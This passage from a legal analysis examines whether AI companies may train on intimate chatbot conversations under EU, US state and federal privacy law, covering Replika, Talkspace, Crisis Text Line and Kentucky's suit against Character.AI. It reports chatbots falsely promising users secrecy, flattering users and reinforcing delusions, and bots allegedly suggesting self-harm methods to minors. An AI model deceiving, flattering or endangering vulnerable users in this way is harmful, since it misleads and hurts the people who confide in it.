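Training on the man's conversation about his relapse requires more than a lawful basis. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits the use of data about health, sex life, sexual orientation, religion and several other subjects unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interests are not on that list.

Most of the exceptions plainly don't fit. One covers facts that people have manifestly made public, but the man told only a chatbot. Another covers scientific research, but it requires a basis in EU or national law and specific safeguards, so a company can't use it just by describing product development as research. That leaves explicit consent, which the man would have to give in an express statement, for instance by ticking an empty box next to a sentence saying that the company may train on what he tells it about his health.

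Companies can object that they aren't looking for health data and can't recognize every sensitive sentence among billions of messages. Courts have given this argument some support. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that search engines must comply with the rules on sensitive data within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice means acting when someone asks for a link to be removed. In May 2025 a higher regional court in Cologne reasoned similarly when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts. It held that the ban on processing sensitive data covered facts about third parties in those posts only after the person concerned objected.

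But in a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. That reasoning fits chatbot conversations better than the search engine case does, because a search engine finds pages that other people have published, while a chatbot company receives the confession directly from the man and could easily ask for his consent. On this reading, a company that trains on his relapse without explicit consent breaks EU law, unless it first removes enough detail to make the message anonymous, which would be hard with details like the bakery and the wedding.

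On the strict reading, the company would arguably need explicit consent even to answer him, because Article 9 has no general exception for carrying out a contract. Few people would want to see a form before getting help, but a company could ask once, when the conversation first turned to health, and ask about training separately.

In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB discussed legitimate interests at length, but on special categories of personal data it only reminded companies of the prohibition on processing them and of the 2023 judgment. So a company can't treat the opinion as permission to train on intimate disclosures.

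### When the model itself contains personal data

The opinion did address Scatter Lab's other argument, that a model holds only numbers. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued similarly in a July 2024 discussion paper that large language models don't store personal data. The EDPB disagreed in December, concluding that a model trained on personal data isn't always anonymous and that regulators have to judge each case, as Slaughter and May's *AI development meets GDPR* explains.

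A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data by querying it, whether deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data, and they can ask for evidence that the model resists known attacks, including membership inference.

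The extraction experiments suggest that a large chatbot could pass this test for the man, because he described his relapse once in a huge dataset. The test would be harder to pass for the woman who talked every night about her violent husband. A company that fine-tuned a small companion model on her conversations would need to show that nobody could recover the names she repeated for eight months.

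If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model as well as to the stored conversations, and the company needs a lawful basis to keep using the model. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, even if the company trained it unlawfully. The company can still face a fine for the training, because the EDPB's definition of development includes collecting and preparing the data (quoted in CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*).

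Data protection law is much better suited to dealing with what a model reveals about the people in its training data than with how it affects everyone else. If a company unlawfully trained a model on thousands of confessions, the model might reproduce none of them but still learn which replies keep lonely people talking. That model could pass the test for anonymity and stay in use, although a regulator can order a company to erase a model in serious cases.

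### Italy's decision on Replika

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has applied the GDPR to a chatbot designed for emotional attachment. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion app Replika, €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for using people's data as of February 2023, when the Garante first ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data. It also found that the app had an inadequate privacy policy and no age checks.

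The Garante faulted Luka for not properly telling users its legal basis for using their data. The decision therefore doesn't rule out a companion app training on intimate conversations. If Luka had named a basis for each purpose, the Garante would have had to decide whether legitimate interests could justify training on messages such as declarations of love.

The Garante opened a separate inquiry that comes closer to that question. It asked Luka how the company had trained the model behind Replika, what categories of data it used, whether it anonymized or pseudonymized them, and how it assessed the risks. A finding on those points would be a much more useful precedent than the fine.

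### The proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. Three of its changes to the GDPR would affect training on conversations:

- A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems.
- A new exception, Article 9(2)(k), would cover sensitive data that turns up incidentally in AI training.
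- A narrower definition would mean that information isn't personal data for a company that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* points out that the GDPR's obligations would then not apply to that company.

The exception for sensitive data would matter most to the man, but it might not cover his message. Health data can turn up incidentally in a collection of web pages. It is harder to call it incidental in the records of a chatbot that millions of people use for emotional support, and harder still in those of a companion app. The narrower definition could also weaken his protection, because a contractor who received the conversation without his name might be able to treat it as ordinary text, even though the company that holds his account could still identify him.

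In February, the member states were negotiating through the Council of the EU over a *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). In a second compromise dated 15 April, they opposed Article 88c, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EU's data protection authorities, by contrast, had supported the article on condition that it came with safeguards.

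Companies could already rely on legitimate interests before the Commission proposed Article 88c, as Opinion 28/2024 confirms, and they still can if the article is dropped. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* argues that the article would have clarified the law without changing it substantially. It also notes that, with or without the amendment, people's right to object becomes largely theoretical once a model has trained on their data.

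Others regret the member states' decision. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports both Article 88c and the exception for sensitive data. Its main objection is that the member states also dropped a proposal to let a body other than the EDPB help decide when data stops being personal. It argues that regulators resist any meaningful limit on what counts as personal data.

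That was the position in June 2026. The Council and the European Parliament must both agree to the changes before they become law, and until then the existing rules apply.

### California's right to limit

The United States has no general federal privacy law, and HIPAA doesn't cover most chatbots, so the man's protection there depends largely on which state he lives in.

If he lives in Los Angeles, the California Consumer Privacy Act treats information about his health as sensitive. He has the right to tell a company to limit its use of sensitive information to what an average customer would expect when requesting the service, plus certain other purposes. The company can use the information until he objects, whereas in the EU it would have to ask first.

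The law has two large exceptions to his right that may allow training. A company can still use the information to "improve, upgrade, or enhance" its own service, which is how companies describe training. The right also doesn't apply if the company isn't using the information to infer characteristics about a person. A company could argue that it trains on the man's message to learn how to respond to relapse, not to learn anything about him.

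These arguments have limits, because California also requires a company's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, and to fit either what people expect or another disclosed, compatible purpose. The man could argue that using chats about his relapse to build an entirely new model goes beyond improving the service he signed up for. Even so, the right to limit probably protects him better against advertising than against training. A company that inferred from his chats that he was a recovering drinker, and used that to choose ads, would have trouble relying on either exception.

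California has gone further than most states on personal data inside models. Since January 2025, its definition of personal information has covered AI systems that can output such information. The EDPB takes a similar approach but considers how likely extraction is, rather than whether the system is capable of producing the information. Since January 2026, California has also required companies to assess the risks of processing sensitive information, though they have until the end of 2027 to assess processing already under way.

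### States that require an opt-in for health data

Some other states are stricter. Virginia and Colorado require consent before a company processes sensitive data, although Virginia's law refers to a health diagnosis, and the man may not have mentioned one. Maryland generally allows companies to process sensitive data only when strictly necessary for a product or service the person requested. Using the man's messages to answer him about telling Marta meets that standard, but using them to train a later model probably doesn't.

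Washington's My Health My Data Act is the most relevant of these laws. It covers information that can reasonably be linked to a person and that identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health, including treatment. A company needs consent to collect or process such information beyond what is necessary to provide the service. It can't get this consent through general terms of use or a deceptively designed screen.

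If the man lived in Seattle, then, his click in January would almost certainly not be enough. The company could answer his question about Marta, but it would need a separate opt-in to train on it. It could try to avoid needing the opt-in by de-identifying the message first, but it would then have to ensure that nobody could reasonably link the text to him.

This definition applies however the company receives the information, so a relapse mentioned in an ordinary chat should count as much as a record from a connected health app. Courts have not settled how the act applies to chatbot training. An early lawsuit under it, filed against Amazon in 2025, concerned location data from phone apps.

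### Broken promises and quiet changes

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices nationwide. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company promises not to train on a conversation and then trains on it anyway, the FTC has a straightforward case.

The agency has also pursued companies that changed their terms after collecting people's data. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' information, then rewrote its policy and rented the information to marketers. In 2023 it made similar allegations against 1Health, a genetic testing company. In February 2024 the FTC warned that quietly changing terms to allow AI training on people's data could be unfair or deceptive.

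The FTC would find it hard to challenge Anthropic's 2025 change in terms, because users saw a pop-up and had to make a choice. The change is most open to challenge where users resumed old chats, because the new terms then applied to everything they had written in those chats under the earlier promise. The FTC could reasonably ask whether the pop-up made that clear.

The rule against deception could also apply when a chatbot promises secrecy. If the chatbot tells the man that his relapse will stay between them, accurate terms of service wouldn't necessarily protect the company, because small print usually can't correct a misleading claim made directly to the customer. The company could reply that it had never approved the promise and that the model had made a mistake. That defence would be weaker if the company had done nothing despite knowing that its chatbot often made such promises.

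The FTC would find it harder to show that default training is unfair when a company has disclosed it. It would need to show that the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company would argue that users can avoid any injury by opting out. The FTC could answer that people can't reasonably use a setting they don't know exists. Most users in Grosse and Ebert's survey didn't know they could opt out. But the FTC would also have to prove the injury, which is difficult if the model never reveals what anyone confided.

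The FTC is investigating leading AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies. The request for privacy policies could lead the agency to examine promises about training, but the reports don't show that intimate conversations are a focus. An investigation doesn't establish that anyone broke the law.

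### The same confession in three places

The man might have told the chatbot other things on Saturday night, for example that he was having an affair or was deep in debt. The table shows which rules would probably apply if the company trained on each fact in a form that still identified someone.

| What he tells the chatbot | Lyon | Los Angeles | Seattle |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has relapsed | Explicit consent | Right to limit, but training may be exempt | Separate opt-in under the health-data act |
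| He is having an affair | Explicit consent | Right to limit, but training may be exempt | Probably outside the health-data act |
| He is deep in debt | Legitimate interests may be enough | General privacy rules, usually no right to limit | Outside the health-data act |
| Marta paid for his treatment | Explicit consent for what it reveals about his health, and a lawful basis for using Marta's data | Right to limit for his health, but training may be exempt | Separate opt-in, because it reveals his treatment |

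Debt gets the least protection in all three places. Lists of sensitive subjects are hard to apply to conversations, because he could mention all four facts in one paragraph. In Lyon, mentioning the relapse could bring the whole message under the stricter rule. In Seattle, the company might try to remove the sentences about his health and train on the rest.

His options for enforcing these rules also differ. In Lyon he can complain to the French regulator for free, and he can sue for distress if he proves that a violation caused it. In Los Angeles he can complain to the state, but he generally can't sue a company for ignoring his request to limit the use of his data. Washington lets people sue under its health-data act, but they must show an injury to their business or property, which doesn't include shame about a relapse. Individuals can't sue under the FTC's rules.

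To win any of these cases, he would need evidence that the company had trained on his conversation. In the EU he can ask the company what it has done with his data, and in California he has a narrower right to know what it has collected. But if the company had detached the text from his account, it might answer that it could no longer tell which conversation was his.

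## Do therapy services handle training differently?

If the man had confided in a therapist, US health-privacy law would probably have covered his message. But the law would still have let the therapy service remove the identifying details and train a model on the rest without asking him.

### Whom HIPAA covers

HIPAA's privacy rule applies to health plans, health care providers, and clearinghouses, which convert health data from one format to another. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the rule covers doctors and psychologists only if they send information electronically for certain standard transactions, such as billing an insurer. A therapist who takes only cash may therefore be exempt. Business associates, which are companies that handle patient information for a covered organization, must also comply.

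So whether HIPAA applies depends on who holds the information, not on how private it is. OpenAI isn't billing an insurer for the man's care or working for his clinic, so HIPAA doesn't cover what he types into his personal ChatGPT account, although many users believe it does. HHS's *Who must comply with HIPAA privacy standards?* explains that the department has no authority under the law over other types of private business. HIPAA would protect the same words if he sent them to a chatbot company that his clinic had hired to handle patient messages.

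### Reusing records without asking

A covered organization can use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations, and for most other purposes it needs the patient's written authorization. These limits end once it has de-identified the records. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) describes two ways to do this:

- **Safe Harbor.** The organization removes 18 types of identifier, including names, most locations smaller than a state, and dates more specific than a year. It must do this for details about the patient's relatives, employers and household members too. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify the patient.
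- **Expert Determination.** A qualified person concludes that there is only a very small risk that an expected recipient could identify anyone, and documents the analysis.

After either process, the privacy rule no longer restricts what the organization does with the data, including training a model on it or giving it to another company. HHS acknowledges that a small risk of identification remains.

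Safe Harbor would remove Marta's name, the town and the date of the wedding from the longer version of the man's message. It doesn't explicitly require removing the names of health care providers, so "Hollins House" might stay. The sale of the bakery and the fourteen months could also stay, unless the organization actually knew they would identify him. Knowing that researchers have re-identified similar data doesn't count as actual knowledge.

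HHS warns that a clinician's account of a patient's life may contain enough context to identify the patient easily. But it wrote this guidance in 2012, long before an AI agent could search the web for details from such an account, such as a bakery and a wedding.

### Therapists' notes and full transcripts

HIPAA gives special protection to psychotherapy notes, in which a mental health professional documents or analyses a counselling conversation. HHS says that, with few exceptions, a provider needs the patient's authorization to disclose these notes, even to another provider treating the patient. This special protection covers only notes kept separate from the rest of the medical record, and it excludes diagnoses, treatment plans, symptoms and progress summaries.

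A thread of messages between a patient and a therapist probably doesn't qualify as psychotherapy notes, because it is the conversation itself, not the therapist's notes on it, and the service may keep it in the medical record. Talkspace has offered therapy by text since 2012. Its *Informed Consent* (2026), which patients agree to when they create an account, says their communications are kept as a transcript in their "medical record documentation".

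The special protection for psychotherapy notes covers most uses as well as disclosures. If transcripts counted as psychotherapy notes, a company would arguably need each patient's authorization before using them to prepare a de-identified training dataset.

Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* shows that a transcript can reveal much more than a therapist's ordinary notes. A nurse practitioner used Talkspace after losing her job late in a pregnancy, and wrote to her therapist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. She later sued her former employer for pregnancy discrimination, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. The employer's lawyers obtained a court order for her records and produced every word she had typed to the therapist. A psychologist told Proof News that a therapist in a traditional session might write only a few sentences about the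 patient's progress.

Talkspace's *Retention Policy* says the company has never given a transcript to a court or lawyer. The policy is undated but mentions ten years of providing therapy, which suggests Talkspace wrote it around 2022, possibly before this case. It also says that a transcript "is not the medical record", but that the company treats transcripts as equivalent to one and keeps them for ten years. A patient would struggle to tell from this which protections apply.

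In-person therapy may soon produce similar records. The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026) reports that mental health providers are increasingly using AI tools to record conversations.

### What Talkspace's patients agreed to

In June 2026 Talkspace launched Tee, a chatbot for adults that the company calls a mental health guide, not a therapist. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Talkspace built Tee on about 450 million pieces of therapy-related data, including diagnoses, interventions, treatment goals and appointment notes. The Chamber says the data was anonymized and came from interactions that "users had consented to share". It adds that some legal observers question whether tools like Tee fully meet HIPAA's de-identification requirements, but it doesn't name the observers or give their reasons.

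Talkspace's documents describe a very broad permission:

- Talkspace's *Notice of Privacy Practices for Members* (2025), effective 19 March 2025, says the company may use de-identified information "for any purpose, without your further authorization or consent". It lists the development of AI tools as an example and makes an exception only where Talkspace has agreed otherwise.
- Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2025), updated that July, says it uses information from therapy, including transcripts, to "build, modify, and develop new products". It tells people who are uncomfortable with how the company uses information not to use the service.
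- The informed consent form, updated in January 2026, doesn't mention training AI. It refers patients to the notice for other ways in which the company may share their information.

A patient who read only the consent form would learn that Talkspace kept a transcript, but not that it might use the transcript to build a chatbot. The privacy policy also mentions patients' "chat sharing preferences" without explaining what they control. Talkspace's claim of consent would be much stronger if it used that setting to ask patients about AI training. If it relied on the notice and the policy instead, patients gave the same kind of consent that the man gave when he clicked in January.

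The Chamber's account suggests that Talkspace began building the model in early 2025, around when the notice took effect. Many of the records probably came from people who had joined earlier, possibly under different terms. The notice says changes apply to all the information Talkspace holds, so a patient who finished therapy in 2019 could be subject to wording they had no reason to read.

HIPAA doesn't require these patients' consent if Talkspace properly de-identified the data, but it may require their therapists' permission. Most Talkspace patients see independent therapists, for whom the company acts as a business associate. HHS says a business associate can de-identify records only if its agreement with the provider allows it, so the legally required permission may be in a contract that the patient never sees.

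Talkspace had used transcripts to develop AI before. Its *Proprietary AI Algorithm Alerts Therapists to Suicide Risk in Patients* (2023) describes a model trained on "anonymized, client-consented therapy transcripts". Some former employees had also accused the company of mining transcripts for marketing, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Talkspace employees claim mobile therapy company mines transcripts for marketing purposes*. Talkspace denied the accusation.

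Conversations with Tee itself have different terms. Talkspace advertises "HIPAA-grade" privacy, which promises a level of protection but doesn't mean that HIPAA applies. The law may not cover the chats of someone who pays for Tee directly rather than receiving therapy through an insurer, although it could if a health plan provided the service. At launch, Talkspace's *Privacy Policy* (2026) for Tee allowed the company to develop new products from users' transcripts. Talkspace's *Tee Privacy Policy* (2026), dated 10 November, bars outside AI providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic from training on the conversations they process for Tee, but the restriction doesn't apply to Talkspace.

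### Does clinical data make a chatbot safer?

Jon Cohen, Talkspace's chief executive, argued for training AI on clinical data in an interview with the investment bank TD Cowen (2026). He said general chatbots flatter users, reinforce delusions and respond badly in a crisis because they were never trained on mental health data. Talkspace fine-tunes its model on its own clinical database.

Cohen is partly right. Web text contains plenty of advice about depression but few records of a therapist helping the same person over several months. Clinical records can also show outcomes, such as whether a patient improved. But Cohen overstates the contrast, because OpenAI has trained its models on ideal responses written by clinicians and reports that they give fewer bad answers about suicide and self-harm.

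Talkspace's best evidence concerns detecting risk. Its *AI supports high-quality, human-first care* summarizes a 2021 study in which researchers developed a classifier to find suicidal content in therapy messages. Given a risky sentence and a harmless one, the classifier would score the risky one higher about 83% of the time. That is useful for alerting a therapist, though far from perfect, and the researchers tested it only internally. The study supports using therapy messages to train a classifier, but it doesn't show that a chatbot trained on them would respond better than a general one.

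None of the studies Talkspace lists on that page compares Tee with a general chatbot. Talkspace also says there that there is not yet "hard evidence" that AI makes online therapy more effective.

Even if Tee proved safer, the patients' data might not be the reason. Separate algorithms monitor its conversations for suicide risk, violence, abuse and other dangers, and a clinician can step in. A general chatbot with the same monitoring and staff might be as safe. To find out, Talkspace could build a second version of Tee fine-tuned only on conversations written by therapists, keep the same safeguards, and have independent clinicians rate both versions without knowing which was which. If the second version did as well, the company would have little reason to use patients' records.

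### Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit whose volunteers counsel people by text message, gave Loris.ai, a for-profit company it partly owned, access to anonymized conversations. Loris used them to develop software that helps customer service agents judge customers' feelings and respond to them. Critics objected after Politico reported on the arrangement in January 2022, and Crisis Text Line ended it on 31 January. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that the helpline asked Loris to delete the data and said that Loris had not accessed any since early 2020.

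danah boyd, a technology researcher and founding board member, explained how the board had reached this point. boyd (2022), in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, describes several uses of the conversations beyond helping the person who sent the message. The helpline used them to train its counsellors, to decide who needed help most urgently when there weren't enough counsellors, and to support outside research. boyd thought it would have been unethical not to use them for training counsellors, even without explicit consent, because what the helpline learned from one person could help the next.

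She supported Loris for a similar reason. The company was originally going to teach crisis counsellors' skills to people in other jobs, and boyd hoped that spreading those skills would reduce the need for a crisis line. The helpline also needed money and could have profited from its stake in Loris. It refused to sell data outright and gave Loris only controlled access to scrubbed conversations. boyd later wrote that she would not have voted for the arrangement had she known what she knew by 2022.

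EPIC (2022), a privacy group that had previously praised how the helpline handled data, argued that neither scrubbing the data nor changing the terms of service could make the arrangement ethical. It objected to anyone extracting commercial value from people's most vulnerable moments. EPIC also pointed out that the helpline had promised on its website in 2016 that it would "never ever ever" use the data commercially.

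HIPAA probably would not have prevented Crisis Text Line from sharing conversations. The service doesn't appear to bill insurers, so it is unlikely to count as a covered provider. Even if it did, HIPAA would have permitted it to share properly de-identified conversations.

### Can someone in a crisis agree?

Crisis Text Line said texters had all consented, because an automatic reply to their first message pointed them to its terms and privacy policy. The disclosure ran to 50 paragraphs, according to The Waltonian's *The Crisis Text Line Responds to Scrutiny Over Sharing Data With For-Profit*. boyd had never believed people would read it. She made sure counsellors knew that texters could delete their data by sending a codeword, but counsellors were trained to explain this only to those who asked.

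Clearly telling texters how their data would be used might not have solved the consent problem. Porcaro (2022), in *The Real Harm of Crisis Text Line's Data Sharing*, imagines the helpline replying that it will use the conversation to help a for-profit company build a customer service tool. Some people would presumably stop texting. Others would continue because they urgently needed help, so their continuing would be weak evidence that they accepted the use of their data.

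Someone in a crisis can agree to receive help, and may also be able to agree to other uses of their words, since distress doesn't always remove the capacity to decide. But a helpline can't easily judge that capacity from a first message, and it shouldn't make a suicidal person read about data sharing before a counsellor replies. It would be better to ask days later, as with the man's relapse.

Some uses can be justified without consent. Sorting messages by urgency helps people in the same situation as the person writing, and the helpline couldn't do it well without learning from earlier conversations. These reasons don't apply to training customer service software. Training a chatbot for people in crisis would fall between the two, and whether it was justified would depend on whether the chatbot worked and whether the helpline controlled how others used it.

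### BetterHelp and Utah's chatbot law

The FTC can act against mental health services that HIPAA doesn't cover. In 2023 it accused BetterHelp, an online counselling company, of promising to keep users' health information private and then sharing it with Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The information included email addresses and whether people had been in therapy before. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million without admitting wrongdoing. *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026) groups the case with FTC orders against the health companies GoodRx and Cerebral.

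The BetterHelp order bans the company from sharing health data for advertising and requires clear, specific consent before it discloses personal information to certain outside companies for other purposes. The order doesn't address training AI on counselling conversations. BetterHelp might need users' consent to send identifiable messages to an AI developer, but the order wouldn't obviously stop it from training its own model.

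In 2025, Utah passed a law specifically about mental health chatbots. Companies must tell users they are talking to an AI, and can't use what people type to target advertising. They also can't sell or share users' messages or identifiable health information, with exceptions such as when the service needs to share them to work.

These rules don't require a company to get patients' consent before training its own model on their conversations. The law does give companies a defence against some state charges if they meet several conditions, including documenting their training data. That documentation could help a regulator find out whether a chatbot was trained on patients' conversations.

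The law covers a chatbot if its company presents it as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe it can. Tee probably qualifies, even though Talkspace says it isn't therapy. A general assistant usually wouldn't, so the law probably wouldn't protect the man if he lived in Utah and asked one how to tell Marta.

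## What protects minors?

Suppose the woman with the violent husband has an 11-year-old son and a 15-year-old daughter, and both have started telling a companion app what happens at home. The main US federal law on children's privacy covers only the son, because it applies only to children under 13.

Many young people could be confiding in AI. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against Character.AI cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of teenagers had used AI companions, and another in which 38% of students found AI easier to talk to than their parents. Four of the six large developers in the Stanford study appeared to train on children's chats.

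### COPPA's line at thirteen

The FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), which implements the 1998 Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), requires a company to notify parents and get their verifiable consent before it collects, uses or discloses personal information from a child under 13. That information includes anything the child writes about himself or his parents, such as a description of a fight in the kitchen, once the company links it to his account or another identifier.

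A company has these duties if its service is directed to children, which the FTC judges from things like its subject matter, characters and audience. If only part of a general service is directed to children, the company must treat everyone using that part as a child. But if children aren't the main audience, the company can ask users' ages and apply the rule only to those who say they are under 13. Character.AI has hosted chatbots based on *Paw Patrol*, *Bluey* and *Sesame Street*, which would support the argument that part of it was directed to children.

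A general service also has these duties if it has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting information from a child under 13. It gains that knowledge if the son enters his real birth date, or if his mother writes in to complain. But it has no duty to investigate, so the rule usually doesn't apply if he enters a false date.

It is less clear what happens if a child mentions his age in a chat. FTC staff guidance on message boards suggests that a child's post may not give the company knowledge of his age if nobody there is aware of the post. A chatbot might reply to "I'm in fifth grade," and a classifier might label the account as a child's, without any employee reading the message. It is unsettled whether the company then "knows" the user is a child, and this standard gives companies a reason to avoid finding out.

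Getting a parent's consent involves three steps:

1. The company sends the parent a notice explaining what it wants to collect, how it will use the information and who else will receive it.
2. The parent agrees through a method reasonably designed to show that they are the parent, such as a signed form, a card payment or a call to trained staff. The amended rule adds three methods, according to the law firm Venable (2025). One of them starts with a text message, as *The FTC Issues Final COPPA Rule Amendment* explains.
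3. The parent can later review what the company has collected, have it deleted and stop further collection.

Either parent can do all this. In this family, the father could consent and then ask to see what his son had written.

### When a company needs separate consent to train

The FTC amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of it. Companies must now let parents agree to the collection and use of their child's information without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In commentary quoted by American Legal Blogger, the FTC says that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral. Mondaq's *The FTC's Updated COPPA Rule* lists payment processing, content delivery and safety monitoring as integral.

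If the son's app runs on another company's model, the app can send his message to that company to get a reply under his mother's general consent. If the company also wants to train on the message, the app must ask her separately. If she refuses, he can still use the app. Venable points out that the rule doesn't specify how or when to ask.

A company doesn't need to make the separate request when it trains its own model, because no third party receives anything. The mother must still agree to the company's use of her son's messages, and the notice must cover training. But the company can put chatting and training into a single request, so she must accept both or keep him off the app. A large developer that runs and trains its own chatbot therefore faces fewer consent requirements than a small app that shares its data, even though the large developer's model may reach many more people.

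Other parts of the rule limit training indirectly. A company can't require a child to hand over more information than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. This has less effect on training than it might, because the chat itself is necessary and training only reuses it. The limit on retention is more useful. A company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose for which it was collected, and the amended rule explicitly bars keeping it indefinitely. The company must also publish its reasons for keeping the data and a timetable for deleting it.

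### Amazon's recordings of children

The FTC had already applied the retention limit to training. In May 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's voice recordings from Alexa, its voice assistant, indefinitely unless a parent asked for their deletion. Amazon kept them partly to improve Alexa's speech recognition, and they were valuable for this because children's speech differs from adults'. The FTC also alleged that Amazon sometimes kept written transcripts when parents asked for deletion.

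Amazon denied breaking the law but agreed to pay $25 million. The order required it to delete inactive child accounts and certain recordings, and barred it from creating or improving its products with data that people had asked it to delete. Amazon did not have to destroy any models it had already trained, unlike Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children that had settled with the FTC a year earlier.

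The case matters for chatbots because the FTC's objection didn't depend on a lack of consent. Amazon had a process for getting parents' permission, and better speech recognition would benefit children, but neither fact entitled it to keep the recordings for as long as they might be useful. A chatbot company that kept the son's messages in a training archive for years would be open to the same complaint. But the case was settled, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning, and the case wouldn't help a 15-year-old.

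### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

On 8 January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and its two founders. Most of the complaint concerns what the chatbots said to minors about sex, suicide and drugs. Two of its five counts deal directly with training.

The first count alleges that the company deceived users by "retroactively repurposing user data" to fine-tune its model, and hid that it used children's data this way. The second alleges that the company drew children into disclosing emotional and health-related matters with chatbots that imitated friendship. It then allegedly used what they said to train its model and earn subscription revenue, without an effective way to get parents' consent. Other counts rely on Kentucky's privacy laws, including a new act that classifies data from known children under 13 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent.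 Kentucky also argues that the company was unjustly enriched.

The complaint deliberately makes no federal claim, so Kentucky doesn't have to prove a violation of COPPA. Kentucky's consumer protection law bans unfair and deceptive practices whatever the customer's age, so the suit may help the daughter more than anything in COPPA. It is also easier for other states to copy. In Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), lawyers at O'Melveny, a firm that defends companies, call the complaint a template for other states.

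Kentucky still has to show what happened, and its counts on data don't identify which models Character.AI trained on which conversations. There is also some tension in its account of what the company knew. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI tracked usage by age group, including children under 13, but also infers from the company's promise to start identifying minors that the company didn't know which users were minors. Both could be true if the company had figures for users who gave their real age and didn't know the ages of the rest. It would then clearly meet a test of actual knowledge only for the users who gave their real age.

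Kentucky wants an injunction, the company's gains from the alleged conduct, and $2,000 for each wilful violation. It says thousands of Kentuckians under 18 use the service. If a court counted one violation for each of 5,000 minors, the penalty would be $10 million, but the court could instead count each misleading statement or each conversation. Kentucky doesn't specifically ask the court to order the company to delete a model.

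In *Kentucky AG's lawsuit says AI company 'preys' on youth* (2026), the company told the Kentucky Lantern that it was reviewing the allegations and that young users' safety was among its highest priorities. It said it had gone "much further than the law requires" by removing open-ended chats for Americans under 18, which it did in November 2025. It also said it was disappointed that the state had sued instead of continuing their talks, but none of these comments address the claim about training.

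Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that Kentucky filed an unredacted complaint with further examples on 7 October 2026. In one, a chatbot allegedly suggested that someone considering self-harm try cutting in different areas. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of these chats aren't clear and that the filing doesn't give everyone's age.

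The company filed for bankruptcy the same month. Bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer laws, though it restricts how the state can collect money. No court appears to have ruled on Kentucky's claims yet. Kentucky has also joined more than 40 attorneys general in asking the bankruptcy court to protect users' data, according to *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026).

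### The gap between 13 and 17

The daughter is too old for COPPA, so federal law mostly treats her like any other customer, even though she is too young for that. The FTC can act if a company deceives her or treats her unfairly, but no general federal rule requires anyone's consent before a company trains on her chats.

A teenager's own acceptance of the terms is a weak form of consent. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), a mother who had sued Character.AI said the company forced the family into arbitration, citing a contract her son had supposedly accepted at 15. Minors can usually cancel contracts because courts doubt their judgement. It would be odd to let a teenager cancel a car purchase but hold her to a clause that lets a company train AI on her account of abuse.

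State laws that took effect in 2025 and 2026 fill part of the gap:

- **New York** has the rule that bears most directly on training. Since June 2025, a company that knows a user is 13 to 17 has needed her informed consent for any use of her data that isn't strictly necessary for a listed purpose. The law lists internal operations but excludes research and development from them, so training a later model probably requires consent. The company must make refusing the most prominent option.
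- **Colorado** has since October 2025 required consent before a company uses a design feature to significantly increase or extend a known minor's use of a service. A chatbot trained to keep teenagers talking might qualify, though no court appears to have decided this.
- **California** has since January 2026 treated data about people known to be under 16 as sensitive. The daughter can therefore limit its use, but the exceptions that may allow training on adults' data apply to hers as well. A separate law requires companion chatbots to remind known minors to take breaks and to have a procedure for suicidal users. It doesn't restrict training.

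The draft California ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media reportedly agreed on in January 2026 would limit the sale of minors' data, according to Bloomberg Government. That limit wouldn't stop a company from training its own model on the data. A bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025 would ban AI companions for minors altogether.

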